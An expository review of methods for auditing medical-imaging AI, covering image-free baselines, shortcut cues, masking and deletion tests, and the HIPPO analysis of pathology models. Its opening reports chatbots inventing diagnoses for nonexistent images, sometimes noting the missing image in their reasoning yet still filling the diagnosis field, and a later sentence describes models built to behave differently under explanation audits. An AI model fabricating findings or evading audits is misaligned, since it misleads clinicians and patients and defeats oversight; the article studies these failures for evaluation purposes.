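In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar prompt, which again falsely claimed to have one attachment. The models had to fill in a form that let them leave the diagnosis blank. With no information about the patient, Claude declined every time. Gemini invented a diagnosis in about 6 per cent of the chest X-ray requests, and GPT-5.4 invented one in 11 per cent of the chest X-ray requests and 19 per cent of the skin requests. These rates are far below the earlier ones, but the form may explain part of the difference.

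Adding one sentence about the patient sometimes undid the improvement. Vohra tested 12 combinations of age, sex and race with each of three image types, running each of the 36 cases 100 times. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36 cases. It named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 per cent of the chest X-ray requests from a 32-year-old Black man, and equally often for a Black woman of that age. Claude still declined in 30 cases, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it answered melanoma 94 times out of 100. It declined all 100 times when the request said "skin lesion" instead. Gemini still invented diagnoses in 3 per cent of requests or fewer in every case.

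Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the answers may reflect disease rates rather than prejudice. Vohra does not claim to determine which. In either case, the model had no image to diagnose from. Of Claude's 94 melanoma replies, 62 mentioned the missing image in the written reasoning but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would pass the diagnosis on.

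Developers have also worked on this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that when the images were removed from a benchmark of scientific charts, the older model o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. But Asadi and colleagues found a rate above 60 per cent for GPT-5 on their own questions, so the rate on one set of prompts does little to predict the rate on another.

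### Baselines to publish with a score

Studies that report a model's accuracy on image questions should also report its accuracy without the images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models score almost the same on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about figures from medical papers: 41.5 per cent for SmolVLM2 and 39.2 per cent for Phi-3.5-vision. Without the images, SmolVLM2 falls to 21.9 per cent and Phi-3.5-vision only to 32.3 per cent, so SmolVLM2's score depends much more on the images.

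Even this difference is a net figure. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing examinations, sorts each question by whether the model is right with the image, without it, both times or neither. If p₁₀ is the share of questions it gets right only with the image and p₀₁ the share it gets right only without it, then

accuracy with images − accuracy without = p₁₀ − p₀₁

A 10-point gain can mean that the image helped on 10 per cent of the questions and harmed none, or that it helped on 35 per cent and harmed 25 per cent. Developers should publish both percentages.

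The result also depends on what replaces the image. With no image, Qwen3-VL in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues kept 64.3 per cent of its correct answers. Given random noise or a photograph of a cat, it answered "no" every time, so it stayed correct only where the right answer was "no". Gemma often refused, replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". A blank or absurd image therefore partly tests whether a model detects an invalid input. Using another patient's radiograph avoids this problem because it is an ordinary input for the model.

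A test with shuffled images needs enough questions to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a model trained without images scored 65 per cent on pathology questions with shuffled images and 56 per cent with the right ones. With 100 questions, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Unchanged accuracy with a blank image is also ambiguous, because the model may be ignoring the image or may be unable to answer the questions even with it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found no clear drop on its medical questions and attributes this to how few of them can be answered from the text alone. Yet one of its models had its highest accuracy, 54.8 per cent, when it had no image.

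A model trained only on the text gives a stricter baseline than an untrained guesser, as the ReXVQA result shows. *MedQA-MM* (2026) trains two such models, one on the answer options alone and one on the options and the question, which helps to locate the leak. Neither model was trained on the test questions.

Asadi and colleagues went further and deleted every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed 77 per cent of MicroVQA, and the three models' accuracy fell from 61.5–68.8 per cent to 15.4–23.2 per cent on the questions that remained. Both results partly reflect the severity of the procedure. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49 per cent of the questions by luck. Every model also got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its text-based answers scores zero on them. Asadi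 and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

For a classifier that receives no question, the corresponding baselines are its AUC with the diseased region hidden and its AUC with a mask of the same size elsewhere in the image. Developers should measure both on the finished model and again after retraining on masked images.

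## Is information outside the lesion a shortcut or valid evidence?

An audit can show that a lymph-node model responds to tissue beside the tumour, or that a chest radiograph model still works with the lungs hidden. Whether the model should use that information is a medical question, and researchers disagree on it.

*Beyond Classification* (2026) lists anatomical context, along with scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and image borders, among the cues that correlate with the label but are clinically irrelevant. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies a similar standard to a pneumothorax classifier whose training cases all had a chest drain. AI agents look at where each learned feature is strongest on a row of radiographs and rate the feature from 0 (core evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious). The agents are instructed to treat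 anything outside the pneumothorax itself as potentially spurious, including other findings that tend to occur with it.

Doctors use evidence from outside the lesion. A radiologist who sees the windpipe pushed to one side takes it as evidence of trapped air on the other, although the windpipe itself is healthy. Castro and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a radiologist's report may also rest partly on blood tests or other results, which can matter more than the image. A network trained on labels from such reports can reproduce that part of the judgement only through image features that happen to correlate with those results.

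The strict rule is also hard to apply to cues that have no location. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) splits a network's features for a brain scan into context and content. Context is the average and spread of each feature over the whole image, and content is the pattern that remains. A simple classifier identified the scanning site from the context with a balanced accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.32 from the content and 0.17 by guessing. But the context also predicted the tumour's grade, with a score of 0.77 compared with 0.82 for the content. Some of that information may come from the tumour itself, since the averages include it. Either way, a developer who discarded the context as contamination would also discard some evidence about the disease.

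### Five relations between a cue and a disease

Castro and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram of how a dataset came about, with arrows from causes to effects. To decide which way the arrow between an image and its label points, they ask whether digitally editing the image before it was labeled would have changed the label. Editing a photo of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so the disease causes the appearance, but it would change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so in that case the image causes the label.

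Such a diagram also helps to sort cues, because a cue's causal link to the disease is a better indicator of its reliability than its distance from the lesion.

| Relation to the disease | Example | What would weaken the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the disease | Tumour cells in a lymph node | The disease looks different in other patients |
| Effect of the disease on other tissue | Altered tissue around a metastasis | Another condition alters tissue in the same way |
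| Common cause | Age, which shrinks the brain and raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | The patients have a different mix of ages |
| Effect of treatment | Chest drain in a patient with a pneumothorax | Doctors take the image before treatment |
| Effect of how the image was taken | Traces of an emergency-room X-ray machine | The hospital uses that machine for other patients |

Even a cue inside the lesion can fail when a disease affects the anatomy differently in two populations. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift and say that developers cannot correct for it without strong assumptions. Conversely, the altered tissue that made the UNI model call some normal slides positive could be a reliable sign of metastasis, if metastases cause it in most patients and little else does.

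The same cue can belong in two rows of the table. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* describes a hypothetical classifier that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain shrinkage alone. Both Alzheimer's disease and aging shrink the brain, so the classifier may miss the disease in younger patients and report it in healthy older people. Where patients' ages differ between hospitals, Castro and colleagues suggest giving the model the age along with the image, so that it can assess the anatomy relative to age.

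Boge and Mosig use the emergency-room example to describe the shortcut in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Image preparation can create similar cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) found that the amount of tissue in a patch correlated strongly with whether the patch was labelled as tumour. A model that relies on this cue is most likely to misclassify small pieces of tumour tissue, which surgeons also find hard to assess.

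Referral can create a correlation even when none of these five links exists. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a skin disease and 200 have a harmless marking unrelated to it, so 20 have both. A clinic photographs the 280 people who have either. Among the 200 with the marking, 10 per cent are ill. The other 80 are all ill, because people without the marking are photographed only if they have the disease. A model trained on these photographs would learn that the marking is a sign of health, although the two are unrelated in the population. Castro and colleagues describe a real case of such selection, in which doctors usually send a mole for biopsy only if it already looks suspicious, so a collection with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general.

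### Testing the cue at the moment of use

Let t again be the share of ill patients with a cue and f the share of healthy patients with it. By Bayes' rule, finding the cue changes the odds of disease as follows:

odds with the cue = odds before × t / f

If t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, a model trained on those patients in effect learns to multiply the odds by 4 when the cue is present and by (1 − t) / (1 − f), or one quarter, when it is absent. The model keeps using these factors at any hospital that installs it.

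If only the disease rate changes, the factors stay correct. The model's predicted probabilities will be too high or too low, but Castro and colleagues note that developers can correct for this when they know the new rate. If t or f changes, the factors are wrong. Once f exceeds t, the cue still raises the predicted probability of disease when it should lower it.

In practice, a cue outside the lesion is valid evidence if it keeps its relation to the label in the hospital's own patients at the time the model is used. Chest drains don't meet this standard, even at a hospital whose archive matches the training data, because almost no patients with a pneumothorax have a drain before treatment.

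An auditor can estimate t and f by counting how often the cue appears in images from the new hospital taken at the right stage of care. With 100 ill patients and a true t of 0.8, the estimate of t will usually be within 8 percentage points of the true value. If nobody can name the cue, the auditor can't count it and can only test the whole model on those images.

A cue that passes can still be of little use. Tumour grade predicts several biomarkers, but the doctor already has the pathologist's grade.

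### One cue at two hospitals

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same pneumonia model, each on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients. The lungs look alike at both hospitals.

| Appearance of the lungs | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sign of pneumonia | 60 | 5 |
| Doubtful | 30 | 30 |
| No sign | 10 | 65 |

A model that uses only the lungs classifies the first row as positive, the last row as negative, and the doubtful cases at random. On average it correctly classifies 75 ill patients (60 + 15) and 80 healthy ones (65 + 15), so its accuracy is 77.5 per cent.

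At hospital A, many ill patients cannot stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, which leaves traces in the image. They use it for 80 per cent of the ill patients and 20 per cent of the healthy ones, regardless of how clear the signs in the lungs are. A model trained there multiplies the odds of illness by 4 for a portable image and divides them by 4 for any other. This factor is too small to reverse a decision when the lungs are clearly affected or clearly normal, so the type of machine determines the result only in doubtful cases. In those cases, the model correctly classifies 24 of the 30 ill patients and 24 of the 30 healthy ones.

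Hospital B uses its portable machine mainly for routine checks after operations. It scans 30 per cent of its ill patients and 60 per cent of its healthy ones on that machine. Among the doubtful cases there, the same model gets 9 of the 30 ill patients and 12 of the 30 healthy ones right.

| Hospital | Accuracy, lungs only | Accuracy, lungs and machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77.5 per cent | 86.5 per cent |
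| B | 77.5 per cent | 73.0 per cent |

In this example, the cue changes accuracy by 0.15 × (t − f), which is a gain of 9 points at hospital A and a loss of 4.5 points at hospital B. An auditor who edited the traces of the portable machine out of an image would find that the odds changed sixteenfold at both hospitals. The size of this effect is a property of the model, but whether it improves accuracy depends on how each hospital uses the machine.

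Suppose the cue is instead a change in nearby tissue that pneumonia causes in 80 per cent of patients at both hospitals, and that 20 per cent of healthy people also have. Accuracy is then 86.5 per cent at both hospitals. The machine and the tissue change have identical statistics at hospital A, so no calculation on A's images and labels can show which cue is safe to use. The auditor needs either data from another hospital or knowledge of why the cue accompanies the disease.

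### The breast cancer recurrence score

Whether evidence is valid also depends on the label. In *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict ROR-P, a score that laboratories calculate from gene activity in a breast tumour to estimate the risk that the cancer will return. Patients with a high score benefit most from chemotherapy. The test is not available everywhere and can take weeks, so a model that predicts the score from an ordinary slide could be useful.

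The team compared 14 encoders, 12 of them pathology foundation models and two pretrained on everyday photographs. Each fed an attention-based MIL model trained on 1,384 slides from 1,339 women in the Carolina Breast Cancer Study. They evaluated the models on cancers with oestrogen receptors and without excess HER2 protein, the type for which doctors use the test. The best encoder, CONCH, separated high test scores from low and medium ones with an AUC of 0.809 in cross-validation and 0.850 on 613 slides from TCGA.

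The laboratory had measured the genes in tissue cores one millimetre wide, taken from areas rich in tumour. The researchers therefore expected tumour to be both necessary and sufficient for a high prediction, and they tested this with HIPPO. They took the slides for which a model predicted a high score with a probability above 0.5, then deleted every patch that touched the tumour area. In a second test, they deleted all the other patches instead.

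Deleting the tumour lowered the average probability in every model. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (roughly, the average change divided by its standard deviation), ranged from −1.77 to −0.12. With only the tumour left, seven models showed no significant change and six gave significantly higher probabilities. The change was below 0.23 for most of the pathology encoders but about 0.65 and 0.72 for the two encoders pretrained on photographs, so non-tumour tissue had lowered those two encoders' predictions the most.

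Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues conclude that tumour is necessary for high-risk predictions and, in most models, sufficient. They say this strengthens confidence that the models respond to tumour biology rather than to spurious associations with other tissue. The evidence is good for the models with large effects, but a d of −0.12 indicates only a slight dependence on tumour, even if statistically significant. The tests compared average probabilities, not the number of predictions that reversed. Because every slide's predicted probability started above 0.5, almost any disturbance could lower the average, so deleting an equal area of other tissue would have been a useful control.

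The tumour areas were also approximate. A program derived them from pathologists' pen marks on the glass slides, and a pen outline includes connective tissue and immune cells as well as tumour. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models relied on the marked area than that they relied on tumour cells. It also does not cover low-risk predictions, for which the models often gave the most attention to connective tissue.

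For this label, there is a clear reason to prefer tumour, since the laboratory took its samples there. If the label were recurrence, the surrounding tissue might be equally valid evidence. The researchers compared the models' predictions with actual recurrences, which 107 of 847 women had within ten years. No model did significantly worse than the gene test. But the women had received different treatments, so the researchers could not tell whether the predictions reflected the cancer's natural course or partly the effects of treatment. In TCGA, with 47 recurrences, neither the gene test nor any model separated the patients significantly.

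The team then searched five high-risk slides for patches that would raise the predicted score of low-risk slides. They found 120 such patches, about 2 square millimetres in total, and these also raised the prediction on every further slide they tried. The patches showed irregular nuclei, dividing cells, dead tissue and invasive growth, and they lacked tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes.

### Adding lymphocytes to a slide and to a patient

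A survival model that responds to tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes is using valid evidence, since these cells are a known sign of a better prognosis. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added lymphocyte patches to high-risk slides, which cut the predicted risk by 46 per cent in breast cancer and 59 per cent in melanoma. Each patch had to contain more than 20 cells, including more than 10 immune cells and more than 5 tumour cells. The patches came from low-risk patients, so the appearance of their tumour cells may explain part of the drop.

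In a further experiment, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues imitated lifileucel, a melanoma therapy in which a laboratory extracts lymphocytes from a patient's tumour, multiplies them and returns them to the patient. They did this on 67 high-risk slides by copying each slide's own lymphocyte patches. More than 30 per cent of patients responded to lifileucel in a phase II trial, and one treatment can cost over $500,000, so doctors would like to know in advance whom it will help.

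| Copies of each lymphocyte patch | Average change in predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | −2.2 per cent |
| 10 | −10.8 per cent |
| 20 | −15.3 per cent |
| 100 | −20.8 per cent |

On 18 per cent of the slides, a hundred copies cut the predicted risk by more than half. The researchers call the response dose-dependent. However, attention-based averaging tends to produce such a pattern by itself. If the lymphocyte patches have a total attention weight of A, then with k copies of each their weight becomes

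kA / (1 + (k − 1)A)

If A is 0.05, this is 0.10 with two copies, 0.34 with ten and 0.84 with a hundred. The slide feature moves steadily towards the average lymphocyte patch, so the risk will generally fall in steps if those patches alone would score lower than the whole slide. The gradient is not separate evidence of anything like a drug's dose response.

More importantly, the experiment changes the model's input, not the patient. Boge and Mosig distinguish association, which researchers can measure by observing, from intervention, which requires changing one thing and recording what follows. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues intervened on the slide, but the model had learned from associations between tissue and survival in TCGA. Patients with many lymphocytes may live longer because the lymphocytes attack the tumour, or because a less aggressive tumour both lets in more lymphocytes and spreads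 more slowly. The model would respond to added lymphocytes the same way in either case. Similarly, adding a chest drain to a healthy patient's radiograph raises the pneumothorax score of a model that relies on drains, but drains did not cause the collapsed lungs of the patients it learned from.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues offer the method as a source of hypotheses about who might benefit from the therapy, and say explicitly that they are not assessing whether it works. The melanoma model is a weak basis even for hypotheses, since it ranked patients only slightly better than guessing. Boge and Mosig note that researchers cannot produce a patient whose tissue matches an edited image, so nobody can check an edited slide directly. But researchers could run the copying experiment on pre-treatment slides from a randomised trial of lifileucel. If the hypothesis is right, the therapy should improve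 survival more in patients whose predicted risk fell sharply than in the rest.

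## Is an image with a region removed a fair test?

An audit that removes a region assumes that any change in the model's score comes from losing that region, but the change could also come from whatever fills the gap. Even if the score stays the same, the model may have used the region in the original image, because another part of the image may carry the same evidence.

### Images unlike any in the training data

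A network trained on ordinary scans has never processed one with a grey box in it, so its response to the box is an unintended by-product of training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. About 63 of the 76 points lost were therefore due to the unfamiliar appearance of the images, and the other 13 to missing information.

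The errors also follow a pattern. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Blacking out random regions changed them about as fast as blacking out the regions that LIME had rated most important, so the test could not be used to distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

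In medical images, the bias can make a model look better than it is. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan on which a network correctly detected a tumour. When black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In a necessity test, the auditor removes the tumour and the correct answer becomes "healthy", so a model could pass merely because black patches push it towards that answer.

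They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If qₖ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class k, and pₖ is the share of masked images, then

bias = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

If the model labels 50 per cent of intact scans and 20 per cent of masked scans "tumour", the bias is 0.19. A bias of 0 means the shares did not change. Random masks sometimes cover the tumour, so part of the shift is legitimate. But the shift persisted when the researchers left the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, unmasked.

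As a control, Lotfinia and colleagues hid an area of the same size elsewhere on chest radiographs, which gives an estimate of the effect of masking itself. With MedGemma, hiding the control region changed nearly half as many correct answers as hiding the marked region, so only the difference between the two is evidence that the marked region mattered.

### Retraining, infilling and recalibration

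Hooker and colleagues propose remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a benchmark for heatmap methods. ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a heatmap, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmap identifies the informative pixels. The main experiments trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, although all three had seemed to work without retraining.

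Retraining has a drawback for an audit because it tests a new network instead of the original. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, the original may still have relied on those pixels, and the new network may have learned a substitute for them. The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave retrained on cropped radiographs probably learned such substitutes.

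Developers can avoid the problem by hiding random patches during the original training, so that the model also learns from masked images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half the patches hidden, and masking then changed its predictions much less. This helps an outside auditor only if the developer did it before releasing the product.

Another reply is to fill the hole with realistic content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps edited images close to real ones, and cites medical studies that removed tumours or replaced lesions with healthy tissue. But an infilling program uses the surrounding pixels, which may still contain traces of the removed object. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), a few pixels left at the edge of some rose hips were enough for the program to paint the fruit back in. Widening the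 mask solved this, but around a tumour a wider mask would also remove the altered tissue nearby, so the auditor could no longer separate the tumour's effect from the tissue's. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limits infilling to half the image because its program often adds another object when it fills more.

There is little direct evidence on whether infilling is better than masking for medical audits. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) tests infilling on stomach-tissue patches and brain scans, with gaps that imitate dead pixels, lost MRI readout lines and faults at extreme brightness. These tests measure how well a program repairs a damaged image, not how a classifier responds when a lesion is removed.

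Sridhar and colleagues did compare remedies on brain scans, chest radiographs and breast tissue, but generated infill was not among them. Replacing masked areas with the average pixel value gave inconsistent results. Their own method, MCal, leaves the network alone and corrects its output. If z is the list of raw class scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b

MCal chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction on the intact image. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the network or changing its design, with far less computation.

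An auditor should be careful when using a correction fitted with random masks in a necessity test. Some of those masks will have covered the tumour, yet the target answer for those images was still "tumour". The correction may therefore push the model's answer too far towards "tumour" and make the tumour look less necessary than it is. Applying the same correction to images with a control region hidden would help to reveal this.

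Sridhar and colleagues also cite earlier work on deliberate deception. Because edited images look different from real ones, a dishonest developer can build a model that uses race or sex on real patients' images but not on the edited images that an explanation method generates.

### Do MIL models avoid the problem?

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues chose patch deletion partly because a slide with patches removed is still a valid input for an MIL model, whereas grey boxes cause erratic behaviour and realistic infilling of whole slides remains unsolved. In the closest tested parallel, Jain and colleagues removed parts of photographs from a vision transformer's input by dropping the corresponding squares instead of blacking them out. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and retraining made little difference.

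This is good evidence that deletion is less disruptive than masking. But "valid" only means that the model can compute a score, and the altered slide may still be unlike any it trained on. In CAMELYON16, for example, the smallest outlined tumour covers 0.008 square millimetres, half the area of one patch. The tumour-only version of that slide would contain a few patches, while an average slide has thousands.

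How unusual an altered slide is to the final classifier depends on the attention weights. Let A be the total weight of the tumour patches, z_T their weighted average feature and z_N that of the remaining patches. The original slide feature is

z = A z_T + (1 − A) z_N

Keeping only the tumour changes the slide's feature from z to z_T, and deleting the tumour changes it to z_N. If A is 0.9, keeping only the tumour moves the feature just a tenth of the distance between z_N and z_T, so the classifier's input stays close to the original. If A is 0.1, the feature moves nine-tenths of that distance, perhaps to a value far from anything in the training data. The auditor can check this by measuring how far each altered slide's feature lies from those of unaltered training slides. As a control, the auditor can also cut normal slides down to the same small number of patches. If the model calls those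 positive too, its success on tumour-only slides is weak evidence that it recognises tumour.

Adding patches from another slide creates mixtures that never occur in the laboratory. Suppose the host slide's stain adds c to every patch feature and the donor slide's stain adds c′. If the added patches receive a total weight of A, the stain alone shifts the slide feature by

A(c′ − c)

The shift would occur even if the added tissue were identical to the host's. Tumour-free patches from the same donor slide are therefore a better control than patches from a third slide. They are still imperfect because they may receive less attention than tumour patches and so produce a smaller shift.

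Deleted tissue can also leave traces in the patches that remain. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used patches that do not overlap, and each encoder processed one patch at a time, so no remaining feature was computed from deleted pixels. With overlapping patches, a neighbour would still contain part of the tumour. Traces also remain if a slide encoder mixes information between patches and the auditor deletes only its saved outputs. In that case, the auditor has to delete the tissue before rerunning the encoder.

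### Masks that reveal the label

Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged mainly by its width relative to the chest. A black cut-out along the heart's outline hides the heart but still shows its width, so a network trained on such images can still make the diagnosis. The retinal models of Sourget and colleagues were similarly sensitive to the size of the mask around the optic disc.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, derive how much a mask can contribute. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the image after masking and filling. The information about the label in the altered image is

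I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

On the right, the test should measure I(x′; C | M), the information about C in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the information about C in the mask itself, and I(M; C | x′) is the part of the mask's information that the altered image does not reveal.

Suppose a network has to say whether a lung lesion is on the left or the right, the two sides are equally common, and the mask covers the lesion exactly. Nothing else in the image indicates the side, so I(x′; C | M) is 0. The mask's position determines the side, so I(M; C) is 1 bit. With a black mask, the position is visible in the image, so I(M; C | x′) is 0 and the total is 1 bit. A retrained network can then be right every time, even though no lesion is visible in any image. With a perfectly concealed mask, I(M; C | x′) is 1 bit and the total falls to 0.

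The same leak could explain part of the poor results in the ROAR benchmark. If a heatmap marks an object accurately, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole shaped like the object. A retrained network can learn to recognize the object from that shape, which removing random pixels doesn't leave.

Rong and colleagues developed an alternative, ROAD, which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to make the mask hard to detect. It needs no retraining and uses up to 99 per cent less computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses it to guard against leakage. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heatmaps, so a good score on either is not enough to show that a heatmap is accurate.

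For a region with a known outline, a simpler remedy is to use a rectangle of the same size in every image and place it without reference to the label. Sourget and colleagues used rectangles to remove information about shape, but they fitted each rectangle to its region, so its height and width could still differ between ill and healthy patients.

Leakage mainly affects tests that retrain the model, because a model trained only on intact images has had no chance to learn how the masks relate to the labels. Such a model may still respond to the edge of a heart-shaped hole as if it were the edge of a heart. Deleting patches from the input of an attention-based MIL model leaves no outline, because the model does not use patch positions.

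### Two regions with the same evidence

Suppose a slide has two metastases, A and B. One model classifies the slide as positive if it detects either, and another only if it detects both.

| Tumour left on the slide | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The model that needs only one metastasis behaves like the earlier model with the chest drain and the lung edge. Removing A or B alone has no effect, so an auditor who only removed them separately would wrongly conclude that the model ignores tumour. Removing both has an effect of 1.

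SHAP values also avoid the false conclusion. A and B each receive 0.5, since each raises the score by 1 in the half of the orders where it comes first. But the model that needs both gives the same values, because there the metastasis that comes second makes the whole difference. To tell the models apart, an auditor can compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either metastasis is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are needed.

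The number of combinations makes this difficult. Testing 20 regions one at a time takes 21 runs of the model, including one on the intact image. Testing all pairs takes another 190, and testing all possible sets takes about a million. On a slide of 10,250 patches, the pairs alone would take over 52 million runs. SHAP programs therefore test only a sample of the combinations. The 1,000 runs per image that Sourget and colleagues allowed would cover 50 random orders of 20 regions. In the two-metastasis example, 50 orders would estimate the value of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07.

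The calculation requires a score for a slide with no patches, which attention-based MIL cannot produce because its attention weights must sum to 1 across the patches. One solution is to add the regions to a normal slide and use that slide's original score as the starting point.

Grouping the tissue by hypothesis usually takes less computation. With three groups (tumour, a rim around it and everything else), only seven combinations contain any tissue. Testing them would show whether the tumour and the rim can replace each other, which is the main uncertainty about the UNI model's 13 failures.

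Retraining does not remove redundancy either. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone, so they remove increasing shares of the image and look for a sudden drop.

### Why a greedy search needs controls

A greedy search tries thousands of patches and keeps those with the largest effects, so it will find influential patches on almost any slide. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches with equal attention, and their log-odds scores vary randomly around a mean of −0.4 with a standard deviation of 2, regardless of tissue type. The slide's score is that mean, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40, so the prediction is negative.

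A search for the 2,000 patches that lower the score most will pick the lowest-scoring fifth, which average about −3.2. Removing them raises the slide's score to 0.3 and its probability to 0.57, so the prediction becomes positive. Removing 2,000 random patches would typically change the score by only about 0.01. This random control shows that losing tissue in general does not reverse the prediction, but comparing the search with it makes the search look impressive even when there is no particular tissue to find.

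Running the same search on correctly classified negative slides exposes the problem if their predictions reverse just as often, but it doubles the running time of an already slow method. To save time, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues limited their mutation experiment to slides with fewer than 20,000 patches.

Held-out slides provide a further test, but its strictness depends on what the auditor transfers to them. In the example above, the 2,000 selected patches would lower the score of other slides too, because each patch keeps its low score. For a stricter test, the auditor can search half of the slides and ask pathologists what tissue the selected patches have in common. The auditor then takes new patches of that tissue from the other half, without consulting the model, and measures their effect. If the selection was only random scatter, the new patches will score about −0.4 on average and have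 almost no effect.

### Patches, positions and outlines

Even with good controls, the patch size limits what HIPPO can test. Deleting a patch removes all the tumour cells, lymphocytes and connective tissue in it together. An auditor who wants to know whether a model responds to dividing nuclei or to the cells around them would have to edit the patch itself, which brings back the problem of unrealistic images.

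The method also does not cover models that use the position of patches, such as those that compare a tumour's edge with its centre. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues applied it to a transformer, but used a version without the codes that record each patch's position. In a model that keeps those codes, deleting patches would leave gaps in the tissue, and the model might respond to the gaps. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that some of their edited slides may not be biologically plausible. For example, a lymph node that has lost a large metastasis but kept the surrounding reaction may not exist in any patient.

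Finally, a test of a named region needs an accurate outline. Sourget and colleagues filtered their automatic lung outlines but still found inaccurate ones among the images they selected for the radiology resident. As in the lymph-node tests, an outline that leaves out some of the disease makes the model seem less dependent on it. An outline that is too large also removes other evidence, which exaggerates the dependence. Repeating the test with slightly smaller outlines, as well as with wider margins like those tried on the UNI model, shows how much the result depends on where the border lies.
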